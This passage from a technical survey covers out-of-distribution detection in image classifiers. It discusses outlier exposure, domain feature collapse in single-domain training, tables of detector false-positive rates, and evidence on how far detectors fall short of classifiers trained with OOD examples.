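The notation follows ALOE's loss, without the attacker's changes, and x′ is an outlier. For K classes with predicted probabilities p_k, the loss for one outlier is −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k. With ten classes, a prediction of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others has a loss of 4.15. A prediction of 10% for every class has the minimum loss, 2.30. After training, MSP should be low on outliers and, ideally, on other unfamiliar images.

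In the OpenOOD comparison, outlier exposure beat MSP by almost seven points of AUROC on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10. When Li and colleagues repeated the method with a ResNet-18 and the same outliers, detection improved on most of their OOD datasets but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the outlier photographs.

They also found that the network became less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and that its accuracy fell by more than 10% under covariate shift. The covariate shift tests used corrupted CIFAR-10 images and pictures of the same classes from two other collections. Li and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards uncertainty over a wide range of images. A self-driving car that is better at flagging unknown objects but worse at recognising a truck in fog may not be safer. However, the experiment covered only one network design and one set of outliers,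 so the loss of accuracy may differ with others.

Adding an extra class for OOD inputs has a similar weakness. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans into that class, since they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The same risk appears in the one-dimensional example, where a detector fitted to OOD inputs around 2 has an AUROC of 7.9% on OOD inputs around −2.

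### Training data from a single domain

Many practical classifiers learn from only one kind of image, such as X-rays or satellite pictures. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that such training makes a network discard the information that would reveal an image of another kind. A network that only has to distinguish diseases in X-rays gains nothing from representing that an image is an X-ray, because every training image is one.

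Their proof divides an input x into class features x_y and domain features x_d, which are independent of each other. The network turns x into a representation z, and an idealised form of training minimises

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β sets the importance of predicting the label y. Information about x_d in z increases the first term without helping to predict the label. The best representation that still predicts the labels perfectly therefore has I(x_d; z) = 0, so it contains nothing about the domain. Yang and colleagues call this domain feature collapse.

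They tested detectors on 11 datasets, including tissue slides, satellite pictures, leaf diseases and playing cards. For each dataset they held out a third of the classes as OOD images from the same domain, and used digits, house numbers, everyday photographs and chest X-rays as OOD images from other domains. The table gives average FPR95 for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the ID classes. It leaves out a dataset of rocks, as the summary by Yang and colleagues does.

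| Detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| ReAct | 71.9% | 47.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, pretrained DINOv2 features | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 2.5% |

An FPR95 of 39% is poor for such obvious differences. A colon-tissue classifier did especially badly with MSP, which accepted 38% of MNIST digits and 96% of textures. DINOv2 features, learned from a broad range of images, detected other domains almost perfectly but were worse at detecting new classes within the same domain, where fine-tuning had helped.

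Yang and colleagues therefore used the two sets of features in turn. Their filter uses the original DINOv2 features to measure the distance from a new image to its 50th nearest training image, and flags the new image if this distance exceeds the 99th percentile for the training images. A second detector, based on the fine-tuned classifier, examines the remaining images. The filter will wrongly flag at least about 1% of ID images, and outliers in the training data can make its threshold too loose. This happened with the rock images, which included a marble countertop, and the combined detector still accepted 52.5% of images from other domains.

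The experiments support a weaker claim than the theorem. If the fine-tuned networks had lost all information about the domain, no score based on their features could have detected images from other domains. Yet the Mahalanobis distance accepted only 16% of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the mutual information directly and that real training may discard only part of it. Some of the failure evidently comes from scores such as MSP, which do not use information that the features still contain.

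### Replies from practice

The impossibility theorems cover every OOD distribution in a large collection, including ones that nobody will encounter. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data and benchmarks have properties that make detection easier, such as a gap between the ID and OOD inputs. Far-OOD tests fit this explanation well. An animal classifier is much more likely to receive a photo of a house number than an image designed to match the training data in every feature the classifier computes.

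Independently of Li and colleagues, Balachandran measured how far detectors fall short of a classifier trained with OOD examples, and found that the gaps were often small. For CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the OOD data, the best detector trained only on ID data was within 0.1 points of a linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD data. In most near-OOD tests the gap was 2 to 10 points. The largest gap, 29 points, came from a newsgroup about Mac hardware, where the best detector had an AUROC of 60% and the linear classifier 88%. These gaps are only a rough measure of what a detector cannot learn from ID data alone, because the detector and classifier did not always use the same features, and in one test the detector did better.

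Broad pretraining can also supply information that the ID data lack, and Li and colleagues accept that it generally helps. In their tests on ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of the maximum logit fell from 80% with an ordinary ResNet-50 to 45% with the largest DINOv2 encoder, which was pretrained on 142 million images.

But progress with scale was slow. Even with that encoder, the linear oracle's AUROC was more than five points short of 100%, and the best of six standard detectors did worse than the oracle. When Li and colleagues used OOD images to choose which feature directions to keep, the Mahalanobis distance recovered much of the difference. The encoder had therefore learned features that could distinguish many of the OOD images, but the ID data alone was not enough to identify those features.
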